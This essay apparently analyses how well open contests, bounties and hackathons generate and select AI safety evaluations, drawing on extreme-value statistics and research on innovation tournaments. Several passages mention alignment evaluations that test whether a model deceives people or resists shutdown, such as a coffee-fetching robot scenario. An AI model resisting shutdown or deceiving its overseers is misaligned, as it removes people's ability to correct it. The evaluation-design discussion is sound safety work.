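# How well open crowdsourcing contests generate and select good AI safety evaluations

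## What AI safety evaluations are and how open contests collect them

An AI safety evaluation is a repeatable test of what an AI system can do, or how it tends to behave, used to judge how much risk the system poses. AI companies run these tests before they release a model, and so do government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute. Staff teams and academic groups write many of them. Others come from open contests, which publicly call for entries and reward the ones judges rate best. An entry can be anything from a paragraph describing a test to working code. Organisers hope that a few of the many entrants will think of tests that specialists missed. Whether a contest is worth its cost depends first on what counts as a good evaluation.

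*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) divides these tests into two classes. A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model can do something that could cause serious harm, such as finding and exploiting flaws in software. An alignment evaluation tests whether a model behaves as its developers and users intend, for example whether it deceives them. Shevlane and colleagues would treat a model as highly dangerous if it were capable enough to cause extreme harm when misused or misaligned, and would want very strong assurance from alignment evaluations before anyone deployed it.

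### The parts of an evaluation

An evaluation has four parts: a task, an environment in which the model works, a scoring rule, and reference results for interpreting the score. Cybench, a dangerous-capability evaluation for hacking, has all four. Its tasks are forty professional-level "capture the flag" challenges, according to the Center for AI Safety's 2025 newsletter *An Open Letter Attempts to Block OpenAI Restructuring*. In such a challenge, the model must typically break into a deliberately flawed system and retrieve a hidden string, the flag. The environment is a computer that holds the flawed system, and the scoring rule compares the string the model submits with the true one. The reference results are the times that people needed, which run to days for the hardest tasks, according to Coefficient Giving's call for grant proposals, *Capability evaluations are not on track*.

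One example of an alignment evaluation comes from the comments under METR's *Bounty*, a call for test tasks. METR evaluates AI agents (models that act over many steps, for instance by running commands). A reader proposed a simulated robot that has to fetch coffee while somebody tries to switch it off. METR replied that it would like to test whether a model can avoid shutdown when told to, but not whether a model would resist shutdown unprompted. The second test, which differs only in leaving out the instruction to avoid shutdown, is the alignment evaluation. The task is to fetch coffee, the environment includes a person trying to switch the robot off, and the scoring rule records whether the robot interferes. A reference result might be the same model's behaviour when nobody tries to switch it off.

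Alignment evaluations are harder to get right. Shevlane and colleagues point out that a model's statement that it does not object to shutdown is no evidence of what it would do if given a real or convincing chance to preserve itself. The evaluation therefore has to cover many settings and look real in each.

A task with good scoring code is only part of an evaluation. Coefficient Giving uses "evaluation" to mean the whole measuring process, including test conditions and the reporting of results. METR's *Resources* shows some of what accompanies a set of tasks: guidelines for elicitation (getting a model's best performance), instructions for running the model, a way to calculate an overall score, and checks that the results are meaningful. Contest entrants mostly supply tasks and scoring, so the cost of a contest should include the work of supplying the rest.

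### What makes an evaluation good

Six qualities matter here, and an entry can have any of them without the others.

Validity, or how well an evaluation measures what its makers say it measures, is the hardest quality to judge from outside. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 papers that introduced language model benchmarks (sets of test items with a scoring metric). Only 53.4% of the papers offered evidence of validity, 32.4% included a comparison with a human baseline, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. All of these papers had passed review at leading conferences, so a contest judge cannot treat academic polish as a sign of validity.

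In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks to test whether benchmarks for the same concept rank the models similarly. Benchmarks for safety concepts often agreed only weakly. Accuracy on BBQ, a common test of social bias, correlated more strongly with scores on reasoning benchmarks than with scores on other bias benchmarks. Weak agreement does not prove a benchmark invalid, because two teams may define the same concept in different but equally reasonable ways. But it does mean that a contest judge can learn little about what an entry measures from its label.

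Headroom is the room left for better models to score differently. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) measures its loss with a saturation index, S = exp(−R²), where R is the gap between the best and fifth-best models' scores divided by the standard error of that gap. S approaches 1 as the top models become indistinguishable. The standard error uses the square root of the number of test items instead of the number itself, so that a few huge benchmarks do not dominate the comparison. A test of 400 items thus counts as 20. If the best model scores 95% on that test and the fifth-best 93%, R is about 0.27 and S about 0.93, and the test no longer separates them. If they score 60% and 30%, R is 2 and S about 0.02. Akhtar and colleagues found saturation in 29 of 60 benchmarks, and more of it in older ones. An entry in a year-long contest may therefore lose part of its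 useful life before anyone selects it.

An evaluation is novel if it measures something that existing ones miss. Even a valid test of a hacking skill adds little if many others already measure the same skill. Coefficient Giving says that existing benchmarks cover only some of the catastrophic risks, and not always at a difficulty relevant to those risks.

An evaluation is reproducible if a second tester gets roughly the same result from the same model. Reproducibility tends to fail for mundane reasons, such as a website changing or a scoring script rejecting a correct answer because of its format. *What Makes a Good Terminal-Agent Benchmark Task* (Bercovich, 2026) describes a growing market for test tasks in which writers feel pressure to ship quickly, often without a thorough adversarial review of the code that checks the answers.

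Leakage is the spread of test material into models' training data. A model that has seen the answers can score well from memory, so Shevlane and colleagues suggest that developers and auditors keep some evaluations private. Akhtar and colleagues found no sign that private test data slows saturation, though only 4 of their 60 benchmarks were private. Their index also would not detect that a leaked test was separating models by how much they remember. Public contests make leakage worse. For SafeBench, a prize for safety benchmarks, the Center for AI Safety required entrants to put code and data on the public site GitHub by default, with case-by-case review for dangerous capabilities. METR, by contrast, told entrants to keep tasks and solutions off the public web.

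Another criterion is whether an evaluation is used in real decisions. Shevlane and colleagues have in mind decisions to delay a training run, hold back a release or tighten security. An evaluation that nobody consults for such decisions may still be good research, but it has not made any system safer. Cybench does well on this criterion because the US and UK government institutes and Anthropic had all used it on frontier models by the time of the Center for AI Safety's newsletter.

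### METR's instructions to strangers

METR's *Desiderata* turns most of these qualities into instructions. METR wanted tasks that would take a professional six to eight hours, in fields such as software engineering, cybersecurity and machine learning. It wanted difficulty to rise evenly across the collection, so that testers could extrapolate from gradual gains. It also wanted agents to get stuck for different reasons on different tasks. If every task depended on web browsing, a small improvement in browsing would look like a large improvement in everything. Scores were to run from 0 to 1, with a very competent agent able to pass 0.9 and a very incompetent one unable to pass 0.1. METR wrote this with GPT-4 as its example of a current model, so the six-to-eight-hour target doesn't show what is hard for models now. The reasoning is less dated, and it is clearest where METR compares weak tasks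 with improved ones.

| Requirement | Weak task | What is wrong with it | Better task |
|---|---|---|---|
| No solution online | Write an interpreter for Python | Models have probably trained on Python's own code | Write an interpreter for a novel, esoteric language |
| Same behaviour on every run | Jailbreak the ChatGPT service | The models behind it could change at any time | Jailbreak an open model running locally |
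| Relevance to threats | Sit a mathematics olympiad | Success may not indicate real-world ability | Fix a hard bug from a personal project |
| Safety | Exploit a flaw in a live website | Illegal and unethical | Find and fix a flaw in a site on the test machine |
| Reliable scoring | Answer a yes-no question by digital forensics | The agent can guess | Find a random ten-character string by digital forensics |

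Some of these requirements conflict. A realistic hacking task is the most relevant to the threat, but a model with safety training may refuse it, in which case the tester learns nothing about the model's ability. METR's solution was to identify the underlying skill and test it in a harmless setting. It had no such solution for persuasion tasks, and warned that it was unlikely to accept them because they are so hard to score objectively.

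Experts also disagree about the purpose of evaluations. METR collected tests of general capability, because ruling out particular threat scenarios does not rule out danger from an agent that can carry out expert projects in many fields. Coefficient Giving prefers tests of specific dangerous capabilities to tests of general precursors. Judges with METR's aim could rate a long software-engineering task highly, while judges with Coefficient Giving's could rate it poorly. An entry's "true quality" depends on the purpose it is meant to serve, so organisers who have not settled that purpose cannot expect their judges to agree.

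### Four kinds of call

In a prize contest, organisers ask for finished work and pay only the winners. SafeBench, for example, took entries from March 2024 to February 2025 and named its winners that April. Entrants submitted a paper, or a thorough write-up with source code, and competed for three prizes of $50,000 and five of $20,000. The contest drew nearly a hundred entries, and Cybench won one of the top prizes. *Measuring progress toward AGI* (Burnell and Kelly, 2026) announced a shorter contest, in which Google DeepMind and Kaggle gave entrants one month in spring 2026 to submit tests of five cognitive abilities.

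A sprint, or hackathon, lasts a few days, and teams build an entry from scratch. Apart Research, an AI safety organisation, counts 55 such events with more than 6,000 participants. *The AI × Biosecurity Research Hackathon* (Hoelscher-Obermaier, Raldúa Veuthey and colleagues, 2026) asked teams in a three-day biosecurity sprint in April 2026 for a short write-up, plus code and data where applicable. More than 40 judges were to score novelty, impact, rigour and clarity. Prizes totalled $6,000, so money is unlikely to be the main draw. The organisers also invite top teams to fellowships to continue their work. Many sprint projects are not evaluations, and this event asked largely for defensive tools.

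A bounty is a standing offer to pay for each accepted entry, so entrants have to meet a standard rather than beat each other. METR's bounty paid for three kinds of work. An idea that METR developed into a full specification earned a 10% chance of $200, and a good specification earned $200. For a working task, METR paid three times the cost of having a person complete it, plus a bonus for qualities such as novelty and relevance. A task that would take an engineer on $100 an hour ten hours to complete would earn $3,000, or perhaps $4,500 if it filled a gap in METR's collection and models were unlikely to have memorised it. METR has since paused the bounty indefinitely.

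In late 2024, the AI Security Institute ran a bounty with a deadline. Entrants first submitted a design. Those whose designs passed received feedback and £2,000 for computing costs while they built the task, and could expect £3,000 to £15,000 if it succeeded. The institute carried some of the risk that a SafeBench entrant carried alone. Sprints can prepare people for such bounties. At a one-day event called *AI Evaluations*, a speaker from the institute explained its evaluation strategy in the morning, and teams had from 1:30 to 6:00 to produce a design.

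An open call for single test questions requires the least of each entrant. *Submit Your Toughest Questions for Humanity's Last Exam* (Center for AI Safety, 2024) offered $5,000 for each of the top 50 questions, $500 for each of the next 500, and co-authorship for anyone with an accepted question. The Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the HLE Contributors Consortium (2026) report in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* that contributors made over 70,000 attempts, which yielded about 13,000 questions that the models used as a first filter failed to answer correctly. Expert reviewers cut these to 6,000 candidates and then to a public set of 2,500, with a separate private set held back. The rules barred questions on weapons and virology, so the resulting benchmark tests academic knowledge and does not directly test dangerous capabilities.

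### From call to use

All four formats share the same stages: a call, the entries, screening, development and use. Screening is any step that decides which entries go forward. Its accuracy, written ρ, is the correlation between an entry's score and its true quality. At ρ = 1 the scores rank entries perfectly, and at ρ = 0 selection is no better than random. Development is the work that turns an entry into something a tester can rely on. Either of these two stages can come first. SafeBench judges screened finished benchmarks, so they could inspect what each team had built, but about ninety losing teams had already done that work. The AI Security Institute screened designs, which spares losers most of the work but leaves reviewers to guess which designs will hold up when tested on a model.

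In *The Innovation Tournament Handbook*, Wharton School professors Terwiesch and Ulrich describe a management model of this process called an innovation tournament, which runs in rounds. Organisers start with many raw ideas, cut them quickly and cheaply, then examine the survivors more closely, spending a little in each round to learn a lot. The professors' examples include the start-up programme Y Combinator, which has funded more than 3,000 companies from tens of thousands of applications, and BioNTech, which considered 20 candidates for a COVID-19 vaccine and brought one to market. The model also includes development: according to Wharton Executive Education's *Uncover Breakthrough Ideas* (2023), a tournament yields several good ideas, and the organisation must then invest in them to learn which to pursue.

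Terwiesch and Ulrich teach and sell the tournament method, and they picked their examples knowing how things turned out, so the examples are weak evidence that tournaments beat other approaches. The tournament structure is still useful for thinking about evaluation contests. But Y Combinator eventually learns from the market which of its bets were good, and BioNTech had clinical trials, while no comparable check shows whether an evaluation is valid. As a result, people can use an invalid test for years or never read a valid one.

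### The question in measurable form

Whether a contest was worthwhile depends on the value of the evaluations finally used, per unit of money and expert time, much more than on the number of entries or winners. Let v be the value of one such evaluation (how much it improves the decisions that rest on it), M the money spent, T the hours of expert time and w the worth of an hour. The contest's efficiency is then Σv / (M + wT), and the contest is worthwhile if this exceeds what the same resources would have achieved through grants, staff or contractors. T has to include the hours of judges, mentors and the engineers who repair winning entries. A sponsor can leave out the unpaid hours of losing entrants, but an assessment for the whole field has to count them if those people would otherwise have done useful safety work.

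SafeBench's prize money per winner may be far from the cost of producing an additional benchmark through a contest. The prizes average $31,250 per winner, which seems low for a benchmark that governments use, but the rules admitted any benchmark released after the contest opened, including work that researchers would have done anyway. Coefficient Giving lists Cybench, one of the winners, among the benchmarks funded by its own 2023 call for grant proposals. The prize may have brought Cybench attention or helped it finish sooner, but the contest alone cannot be credited with the evaluation.

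## Why the number and spread of entries matter

SafeBench drew nearly a hundred entries and gave prizes to eight. A sponsor who plans to develop and use only a few entries gains little from the others, even when they are decent. Girotra, Terwiesch and Ulrich point out in *Idea Generation and the Quality of the Best Idea* (2010) that most organisations would rather have one outstanding idea and 99 bad ones than 100 merely good ones. Manufacturers prefer the opposite, because every bad unit is scrap. A contest's average entry is therefore a poor guide to its worth, which depends on how often very good entries occur and how good they get (the upper tail of the quality distribution).

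### The best of n entries

Treat the quality of each entry as an independent draw from one distribution, and suppose for now that judges always recognise the best entry. If F(x) is the chance that a single entry falls below quality x, the chance that all n entries do is F(x)ⁿ. That chance shrinks as n grows, so the expected best rises. For a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the expected best is

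μ + σ·e(n),

where e(n) is the expected best of n draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Its value is about 1.54 for 10 entries, 2.51 for 100 and 3.24 for 1,000. The first ten entries thus lift the winner 1.54 standard deviations above the average entry, the next ninety add 0.97, and the next nine hundred add only 0.73.

A contest that attracts strange entries, many of them bad, can produce a better winner than one that attracts uniformly competent entries, because a wider spread in quality can raise the best entry even when the average is lower. If 100 entries have an average quality of 5 and a standard deviation of 1, the expected best is 7.5. If the average is 4 and the standard deviation is 2, the expected best is 9.0.

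The normal distribution has a thin upper tail. Only about one draw in 3.5 million lies five standard deviations above the mean. In a Pareto distribution, which economists often use for wealth, the chance of exceeding x falls much more slowly:

P(X > x) = (m/x)^(1/γ),

where m is the lowest possible quality and γ is the tail index, here between 0 and 1. A higher γ means a heavier tail. For large n the expected best is close to m·Γ(1−γ)·n^γ, where Γ(1−γ) is a constant (about 1.49 when γ is 0.4). Ten times as many entries therefore multiply the best by 10^γ, which is about 2.5 when γ is 0.4, and this happens whether the contest grows from 100 entries to 1,000 or from 1,000 to 10,000.

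The table compares a normal distribution with a Pareto distribution that has the same mean and standard deviation. All figures are in standard deviations, and the best entry is measured from the mean.

| Entries | Best entry, normal | Gain from one more | Best entry, Pareto (γ = 0.4) | Gain from one more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.048 | 1.42 | 0.096 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 0.0036 | 5.19 | 0.025 |
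| 1,000 | 3.24 | 0.0003 | 14.7 | 0.006 |

With ten entries, the winner from a normal distribution is slightly better than the winner from a Pareto distribution. With a thousand, the Pareto winner is more than four times as far above the average as the normal winner. A sponsor can therefore learn little from the winner of one small sprint about how a mass contest would turn out.

The work of reading entries grows roughly in proportion to their number, so a mass contest is worthwhile only if the best entry keeps improving fast enough to justify the extra reading. De Treville, Petty and Wager (2014), in *Economies of Extremes*, illustrate this with two extreme cases. If values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, a searcher who has found something close to 1 has little reason to keep looking. If values are distributed like lottery winnings, the expected value of the best find grows almost in proportion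 to the number of tickets.

### When to stop inviting entries

The sponsor should invite one more entry only while its expected gain exceeds its cost. Write B(n) for the expected best of n entries in standard deviations, s for what one standard deviation of quality in the winner is worth to the sponsor, and c for the cost of attracting and reading one entry. The rule is to continue while

s·[B(n+1) − B(n)] > c.

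Suppose the sponsor of a weekend evaluation sprint values one standard deviation of quality at $20,000. Three judges each spend half an hour on an entry, at $100 an hour, and outreach and computing add $50, so c is $200. An additional entry is then worthwhile only if it raises the expected quality of the best entry by at least 0.01 standard deviations. The sponsor should stop at about 40 entries if quality is normally distributed, and at about 470 if it follows the Pareto distribution from the table.

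Misjudging the tail of the quality distribution costs a sponsor $60,000 to $70,000 on balance in either direction, so neither reading many entries nor reading few is a safe default. A sponsor who reads 470 entries when the tail is thin spends an extra $86,000 on an improvement worth about $17,000. One who stops at 40 when the tail is heavy saves the $86,000 but forgoes an improvement worth about $146,000.

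The cost of attracting an entry is harder to estimate than the cost of reading it. *Prize Allocation and Entry in Ideation Contests* (Kireyev, 2020) modelled contests on a marketing crowdsourcing platform and simulated changes in their design. In the simulations, a larger prize raised the expected total and maximum quality of ideas but did not necessarily attract many more participants. If $10,000 of extra prize money attracts five more entries, each costs $2,000 before anyone reads it, and the sponsor in the thin-tailed example wouldn't pay for a sixth entry at that price. The money may still be well spent because it brings better entries.

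People reached through extra advertising may submit weaker work. De Treville and colleagues account for this by discounting the number of additional entries. If excellent entries are half as common among the additional entries as among the original ones, a hundred additional entries count as fifty. This works as long as both groups have the same tail index, which the paper treats as a standard assumption.

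Dahan and Mendelson (2001), in *An Extreme-Value Model of Concept Testing*, solved the same problem for firms that test several product designs in parallel. Their answer depends on the cost of a test, c, and on a scale parameter b, which measures in dollars how widely profits vary between designs. With a thin tail of the kind they analyse, the expected best grows as b times the logarithm of n. One more test then adds about b/n, and the firm should stop when this equals c, at

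n = b/c.

With a heavy tail, in the form that de Treville and colleagues restate, the optimal number is

n = [γ·b·Γ(1−γ)/c]^(1/(1−γ)).

If b is $10,000 and a test costs $100, the firm should test 100 designs when the tail is thin and about 900 when it is heavy (γ = 0.4). If the cost of a test halves to $50, the firm should test 200 designs with the thin tail, and its budget stays at $10,000. With the heavy tail, it should test about 2,900, and its budget rises from $91,000 to $144,000. For a contest, if reading entries became cheaper, that would justify a larger total budget only if the tail is heavy.

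De Treville and colleagues applied this reasoning to eleven years of records from a European venture-capital firm. The firm received 3,631 proposals, judged about 766 interesting, evaluated about 700 of those and invested in 35. It turned away the other 66 because its staff were too busy. With a tail index of 0.4, evaluating those 66 would have raised the expected value of the 35 investments by about 3.5%. For an average American fund of $151 million, that is a gain of $5.3 million, while the extra staff time would have cost less than $500,000. Even if the rejected proposals had been 44% less likely to be exceptional, the gain would have been about $3 million.

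The accuracy of the calculation depends on the estimate of the tail index, γ. The researchers could not observe what the rejected proposals were worth, so they estimated γ from the proceeds of 2,037 IPOs of venture-backed companies. Two of their methods gave about 0.4 (±0.07), and a third gave 0.47 (±0.24). IPO proceeds may be distributed differently from the values of the proposals a firm receives.

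### An experiment on the four drivers

Girotra and colleagues list four things that determine how good an organisation's chosen idea will be: the number of ideas, their average quality, the variance of their quality, and the organisation's ability to recognise the best ones. The first three affect how good the best idea is expected to be, and the fourth affects how close the chosen idea comes to it.

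Their experiment tested whether people do better on these four counts when they start alone. The subjects were 44 students in a University of Pennsylvania product design course, all trained in generating ideas. They worked in groups of four on new products for students, for a sporting goods shop in one round and a home goods shop in another. In the team arrangement, the group worked together for 30 minutes, while in the hybrid arrangement, members worked alone for 10 minutes and then together for 20. Each group then had five minutes to agree on its five best ideas. Every student took part in both arrangements, so differences in ability between students could not explain the result.

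The students produced 443 ideas. A panel of 41 MBA students rated their business value from 1 to 10, with at least 20 ratings per idea. A second panel of 88 college students rated how likely they were to buy each product, with at least 44 ratings per product. A rubbish bin that reduces odour scored 6.5, and a system for reading in the shower scored 3.2. In the table, the first figure in each pair is business value and the second is purchase intent.

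| Measure | Hybrid | Team |
|---|---|---|
| Ideas per group | 28.45 | 11.82 |
| Average quality of all ideas | 4.79 / 4.93 | 4.52 / 4.58 |
| Average quality of the best five | 6.03 / 6.20 | 5.18 / 5.30 |
| Average quality of the five the group chose | 4.63 / 4.95 | 4.77 / 4.63 |
| Rank correlation between the group's ranking and the panel's | 0.16 / 0.18 | 0.08 / 0.10 |

Hybrid groups had 2.4 times as many ideas, which Girotra and colleagues round up to "about three times". They found no reliable difference in variance. The hybrid groups' lead in business value was 0.27 points for the average idea and 0.85 points for the best five, and the larger number of ideas can account for most of that 0.58-point gap. If quality follows a normal distribution, the best five of 28 ideas should beat the best five of 12 by about half a standard deviation. That equals 0.58 points if the standard deviation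 is about 1.1, which is almost exactly the spread of the thirteen sample ideas in the paper's appendix.

Most of this advantage disappeared when the groups chose their best ideas. The five ideas that hybrid groups picked were about as good as their average idea, and were not reliably better in business value than the teams' picks. A sponsor who lets teams decide which ideas to submit may lose the best ones before judging.

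The experiment also tested a common argument for brainstorming, that people improve on each other's ideas. Ideas in teams resembled the preceding idea more often, but the ideas that did so were no better, and in one analysis they were worse. Earlier research offers three reasons why teams produce less: members wait while others speak, hold back ideas for fear of criticism, and leave the work to others.

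It is unclear how far this result applies to an evaluation sprint. The students wrote descriptions of about 50 words, in half an hour and without prizes. Sprint teams also have to build their tests, and a programmer and a biologist can build tests together that neither could build alone. The result is a good reason to have participants write down ideas separately before they form teams, but it is much weaker evidence about who should build the tests.

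### What real distributions look like

The ratings in this experiment cannot show whether idea quality has a heavy tail, because on a scale from 1 to 10 no idea can score a hundred times as high as another, even if it is worth a hundred times as much. Girotra and colleagues report that a family of distributions fits data from real organisations reasonably well, but the family allows both thin and heavy tails, so this finding does not establish how heavy the tail is.

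The best measurements come from websites, where companies can observe what an idea achieves. *A/B Testing* (Azevedo, Deng and colleagues, 2018) analysed 1,466 experiments at Microsoft's search engine Bing, in which some users saw a changed version of the site while others saw the old one. The main outcome was the share of searches in which users found what they wanted. The typical change had almost no effect; the middle half of the measured effects spanned 0.036%. The largest gain was 1.525%, about 24 standard deviations above the mean, and practitioners put the value of a 1% gain at hundreds of millions of dollars.

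After allowing for measurement noise, the researchers estimated a tail coefficient of 1.15, or a γ of about 0.87. At that value, ten times as many ideas would make the best one more than seven times as good. *How much does performance differ between people?*, a forum post on job performance, recommends measuring how heavy a tail is, for instance by the top 1%'s share of the total, rather than just asking whether it is heavy. By a similar measure, Bing's tail is extremely heavy. The top 2% of ideas produced 74.8% of the gains, according to a later version of the paper quoted in the marketing newsletter *The inequality of A/B testing*. In a Pareto distribution with a γ of 0.4, the top 2% would produce about 10%.

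One of Bing's outliers shows how easily an organisation can overlook such an idea. *The Surprising Power of Online Experiments* (Kohavi and Thomke, 2017) describes an employee's proposal in 2012 to change how the search engine displayed ad headlines. Managers gave it low priority. When an engineer finally tested it, the change raised revenue by 12%, or more than $100 million a year in the United States alone.

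*Empirical Bayes Estimation of Treatment Effects with Many A/B Tests* (Azevedo, Deng and colleagues, 2019) also cites evidence of heavy tails at Facebook and eBay. But these are all large websites, and the 2018 paper warns against extrapolating from Bing to newer products or other fields. It also notes that a few faulty experiments with huge apparent effects can make a thin tail look heavy. The choice of outcome also matters. The estimated γ was only about 0.25 for two measures of long-run use, although noise dominated those measurements.

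There is reason to expect the value of AI evaluations to be skewed. An evaluation needs both validity and users, so its value behaves more like a product of several qualities than a sum, and multiplying independent factors tends to produce many low values and a few very high ones. But an evaluation cannot be worth more than the decisions it improves, and it is worth less if another test would have led to the same decision. The distribution therefore most plausibly looks heavy-tailed over much of its range and then flattens out. Cybench's success is consistent with this, but a single case cannot show how heavy the tail is.

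Contest organisers could learn more about how quality varies across entries by following them after awarding prizes and recording which ones testers ran, on how many models and for which decisions. They would have to follow a sample of losing entries too, because with data on winners alone they couldn't separate the distribution of quality from the judges' taste.

The shape of the tail also affects how a sponsor should divide a fixed testing budget. *A/B Testing with Fat Tails* (Azevedo, Deng and colleagues, 2020) shows that a few large, precise experiments are best when the tail is not too heavy. When it is very heavy, a firm should test more ideas with a smaller experiment for each, because even a rough test will reveal an outstanding idea. The 2018 version puts the dividing line at a γ of one third. This may not hold for contests, because an A/B test with fewer users is noisier but still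 unbiased, whereas a hurried judge may systematically favour polished entries.

### When the sponsor wants a varied set

Most sponsors of evaluations want more than one winning entry. METR wanted tasks on which agents would get stuck for different reasons, and a government institute needs separate tests for hacking, biology and deception. Needing several different entries mostly strengthens the case for larger contests.

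Suppose a contest receives 100 entries with normally distributed quality, ten in each of ten risk areas. If the sponsor keeps the best entry in each area, the ten winners will average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. If the sponsor keeps the ten best entries overall, they will average about 1.73. Choosing one winner per area therefore lowers average quality by only about 0.2 standard deviations, and it prevents all ten winners from testing the same risk, such as hacking.

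The value of an additional entry rises much more. In a contest with one winner and 100 entries, the next entry raises the expected quality of the best entry by 0.0036 standard deviations. In an area with ten entries, the next one raises it by 0.048, about thirteen times as much. If costs are the same as in the sprint example and each standard deviation in each area is worth $20,000, the sponsor should accept 40 entries per area, or 400 in total. A sponsor who wants variety can therefore justify hundreds of entries even when the tail is thin.

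The calculation depends on entries spreading across the areas, but entrants tend to crowd into familiar topics or repeat one another's ideas. If 91 of the 100 entries concern hacking and each other area gets one, the hacking winner is excellent and the other nine are average. Separate tracks with their own prizes can counteract this. Google DeepMind and Kaggle's contest did something similar by naming five cognitive abilities in its call. Splitting the prize money may do little harm. In Kireyev's simulations, offering several prizes discouraged stronger participants and encouraged weaker ones, but made little difference to the outcome in contests with many submissions.

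Choosing entries because they are unusual is riskier. Kornish and Ulrich (2011), in *Opportunity Spaces in Innovation*, analysed 1,368 ideas that students had generated for new products, services and ventures. The ideas least similar to the others were generally not the most valuable, and ideas similar to many others tended to score higher. A theme may be popular because it meets a real need. But the raters judged each idea by itself, whereas the value of a safety evaluation depends partly on what existing evaluations already measure. A mediocre test of an unmeasured danger can be worth more than an excellent test of hacking when ten others already exist.

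Some sponsors want every entry that is good enough. Humanity's Last Exam, for example, needed thousands of acceptable questions. The expected number of acceptable entries is n times the chance that an entry is acceptable, so it grows in proportion to n, without the diminishing returns of a search for one winner. Average quality also matters more than in such a search. If the threshold is two standard deviations above the mean, about 2.3% of normally distributed entries meet it. Raising the mean by half a standard deviation, perhaps with clearer instructions or a worked example, nearly triples that share to 6.7%. A sponsor with this aim may gain more from helping ordinary entrants than from advertising for more of them.

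## What many people searching at once gain and lose

The best-of-n formula assumes that entries are independent and that their quality doesn't depend on how many people enter. Real contests can break both assumptions, because people who face hundreds of rivals may put in less work and some will submit the same idea. A sponsor has to weigh these losses against the benefit of having many people work on one problem.

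### Several attempts at once

In parallel search, several people or teams attack a problem at the same time without waiting for each other's results. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the rest, the chance that at least one of n succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If each attempt has a 5% chance of success, ten independent attempts have a 40% chance of producing at least one success, and 45 have a 90% chance. But if all 45 teams rely on an assumption that has a 30% chance of being wrong, the chance that at least one succeeds cannot exceed 70%.

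The economist Richard Nelson analysed the strategy for the US Air Force at the RAND Corporation, a research institute. *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited* (Scherer, 2011) sets out in full an example from Nelson's 1961 article. The Air Force wants a new fighter aircraft and does not know which design will work. A prototype costs $10 million and takes 20 months. Each design has a 0.4 probability of being good. A good design needs another $50 million and 20 months to develop, and a poor one needs another $100 million and 50 months. The Air Force develops one design, choosing a good one if it has found any. The last column of the table adds Nelson's assumed cost of delay, $1 million a month.

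| Strategy | Expected cost ($ million) | Expected months | Cost including delay ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One prototype | 90.0 | 58.0 | 148.0 |
| Two at once | 88.0 | 50.8 | 138.8 |
| Three at once | 90.8 | 46.5 | 137.3 |
| Four at once | 96.5 | 43.9 | 140.4 |
| Up to three, one after another | 80.4 | 65.7 | 146.1 |

Building two prototypes is cheaper and faster than building one, because the second reduces the chance of being stuck with a poor design from 60% to 36%. When the cost of delay is included, building three is best.

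Scherer objected that Nelson compared only prototypes built at the same time. The Air Force could also build one, test it, and start another only if the first disappointed, as in the bottom row. This plan is the cheapest if delay doesn't matter, and on these figures it is the best choice when a month's delay costs less than about $510,000.

In his earlier memorandum, *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts*, Nelson (1959) recommended parallel projects when the advance sought is large, the best approach is quite uncertain, and prototypes are cheap relative to the whole system. American officials faced that kind of uncertainty when they backed five ways of making material for an atomic bomb. In December 1941, according to Scherer, centrifuges ranked among the two best options, but by November 1942 the officials had cancelled the centrifuge plant.

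Tests for deception in AI models probably meet Nelson's condition about uncertainty, since specialists disagree about how to build them. Whether they meet the condition about cheap prototypes depends on what entrants must submit. A two-page design costs little compared with a finished evaluation, so a sponsor can reasonably collect a hundred. A finished benchmark accounts for most of the total cost of an evaluation, so collecting a hundred means paying most of that total a hundred times, even if the losing teams bear the expense.

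### Testing in rounds

Sponsors can also mix the two strategies. Loch, Terwiesch and Thomke (2001), in *Parallel and Sequential Testing of Design Alternatives*, modelled a designer with N candidates, exactly one of which is the best. A test costs c and reveals whether a candidate is the best one. Each round of tests also imposes a delay that costs d. The designer should start with the most probable candidates and divide them into k batches, where

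k = √(1/4 + 2cN/d) − 1/2, rounded up, but never more than N.

If a sponsor has 20 equally promising designs, each costs $1,000 to try out on a model, and each round's delay costs $2,000, the best plan is to test them in batches of 8, 6, 4 and 2. The expected cost is $17,000, compared with $22,000 for trying all 20 at once and $31,500 for trying them one at a time. Testing all N designs at once is best only when a test costs less than 1/N as much as a round's delay, or one twentieth in this example. Parallel search is therefore more attractive when tests are cheap and rounds are slow.

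In an ordinary prize contest, all the teams search at once, which suits a sponsor in a hurry. A series of sprints could let later teams build on earlier work, but only if organisers rewrite each brief to reflect what the previous teams found. Loch and colleagues note that without learning between rounds, the only reason to run them one after another is a shortage of resources.

This model assumes that the designer can recognise the best candidate by testing it. Judges of evaluations often cannot, and it is unclear from the theory what to do in that case. In a 1999 draft, Loch and colleagues argued that unreliable tests favour parallel testing, because the designer learns less from each round and needs more rounds, but they reported the opposite in the abstract of the published version.

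Scherer found in his earlier models that the total number of attempts matters much more than their exact schedule. If each attempt has a 5% chance of success and the sponsor wants a 95% chance of at least one success, the cheapest six-round plan starts 6 projects, then 7, 8, 10, 12 and 17. A sponsor should therefore begin small and expand if nothing works. But these models assume the search ends at the first success. The case for making many attempts at once is stronger when further successes also have value, as they do for a sponsor who wants tests of several dangers.

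How a sponsor divides the problem can matter more than either choice. Loch and colleagues borrow an example from Herbert Simon's writing on design, in which a safe has ten dials with a hundred settings each. A burglar who has to find the whole combination faces 100¹⁰ possibilities, but if each dial clicks at the right setting, about 500 trials are enough. Similarly, in a contest with 20 possible tasks and 10 possible scoring methods, a sponsor who can judge tasks and scoring separately has 30 things to test, while one who can judge only complete evaluations has 200. A fixed environment and scoring format, like the standard METR set for its bounty, lets entrants search over tasks alone, but then nobody looks for a better environment.

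### More rivals, less effort

A contest that shares $500,000 among about 600 entries, roughly the scale of the contest to find flaws in OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b, pays an average of about $830 per entry. For somebody whose time is worth $100 an hour, that covers one day of work. With 1,200 entries, the average would cover half a day. SafeBench had $250,000 in prizes and nearly a hundred entries, so its average was about $2,500, or three days of work.

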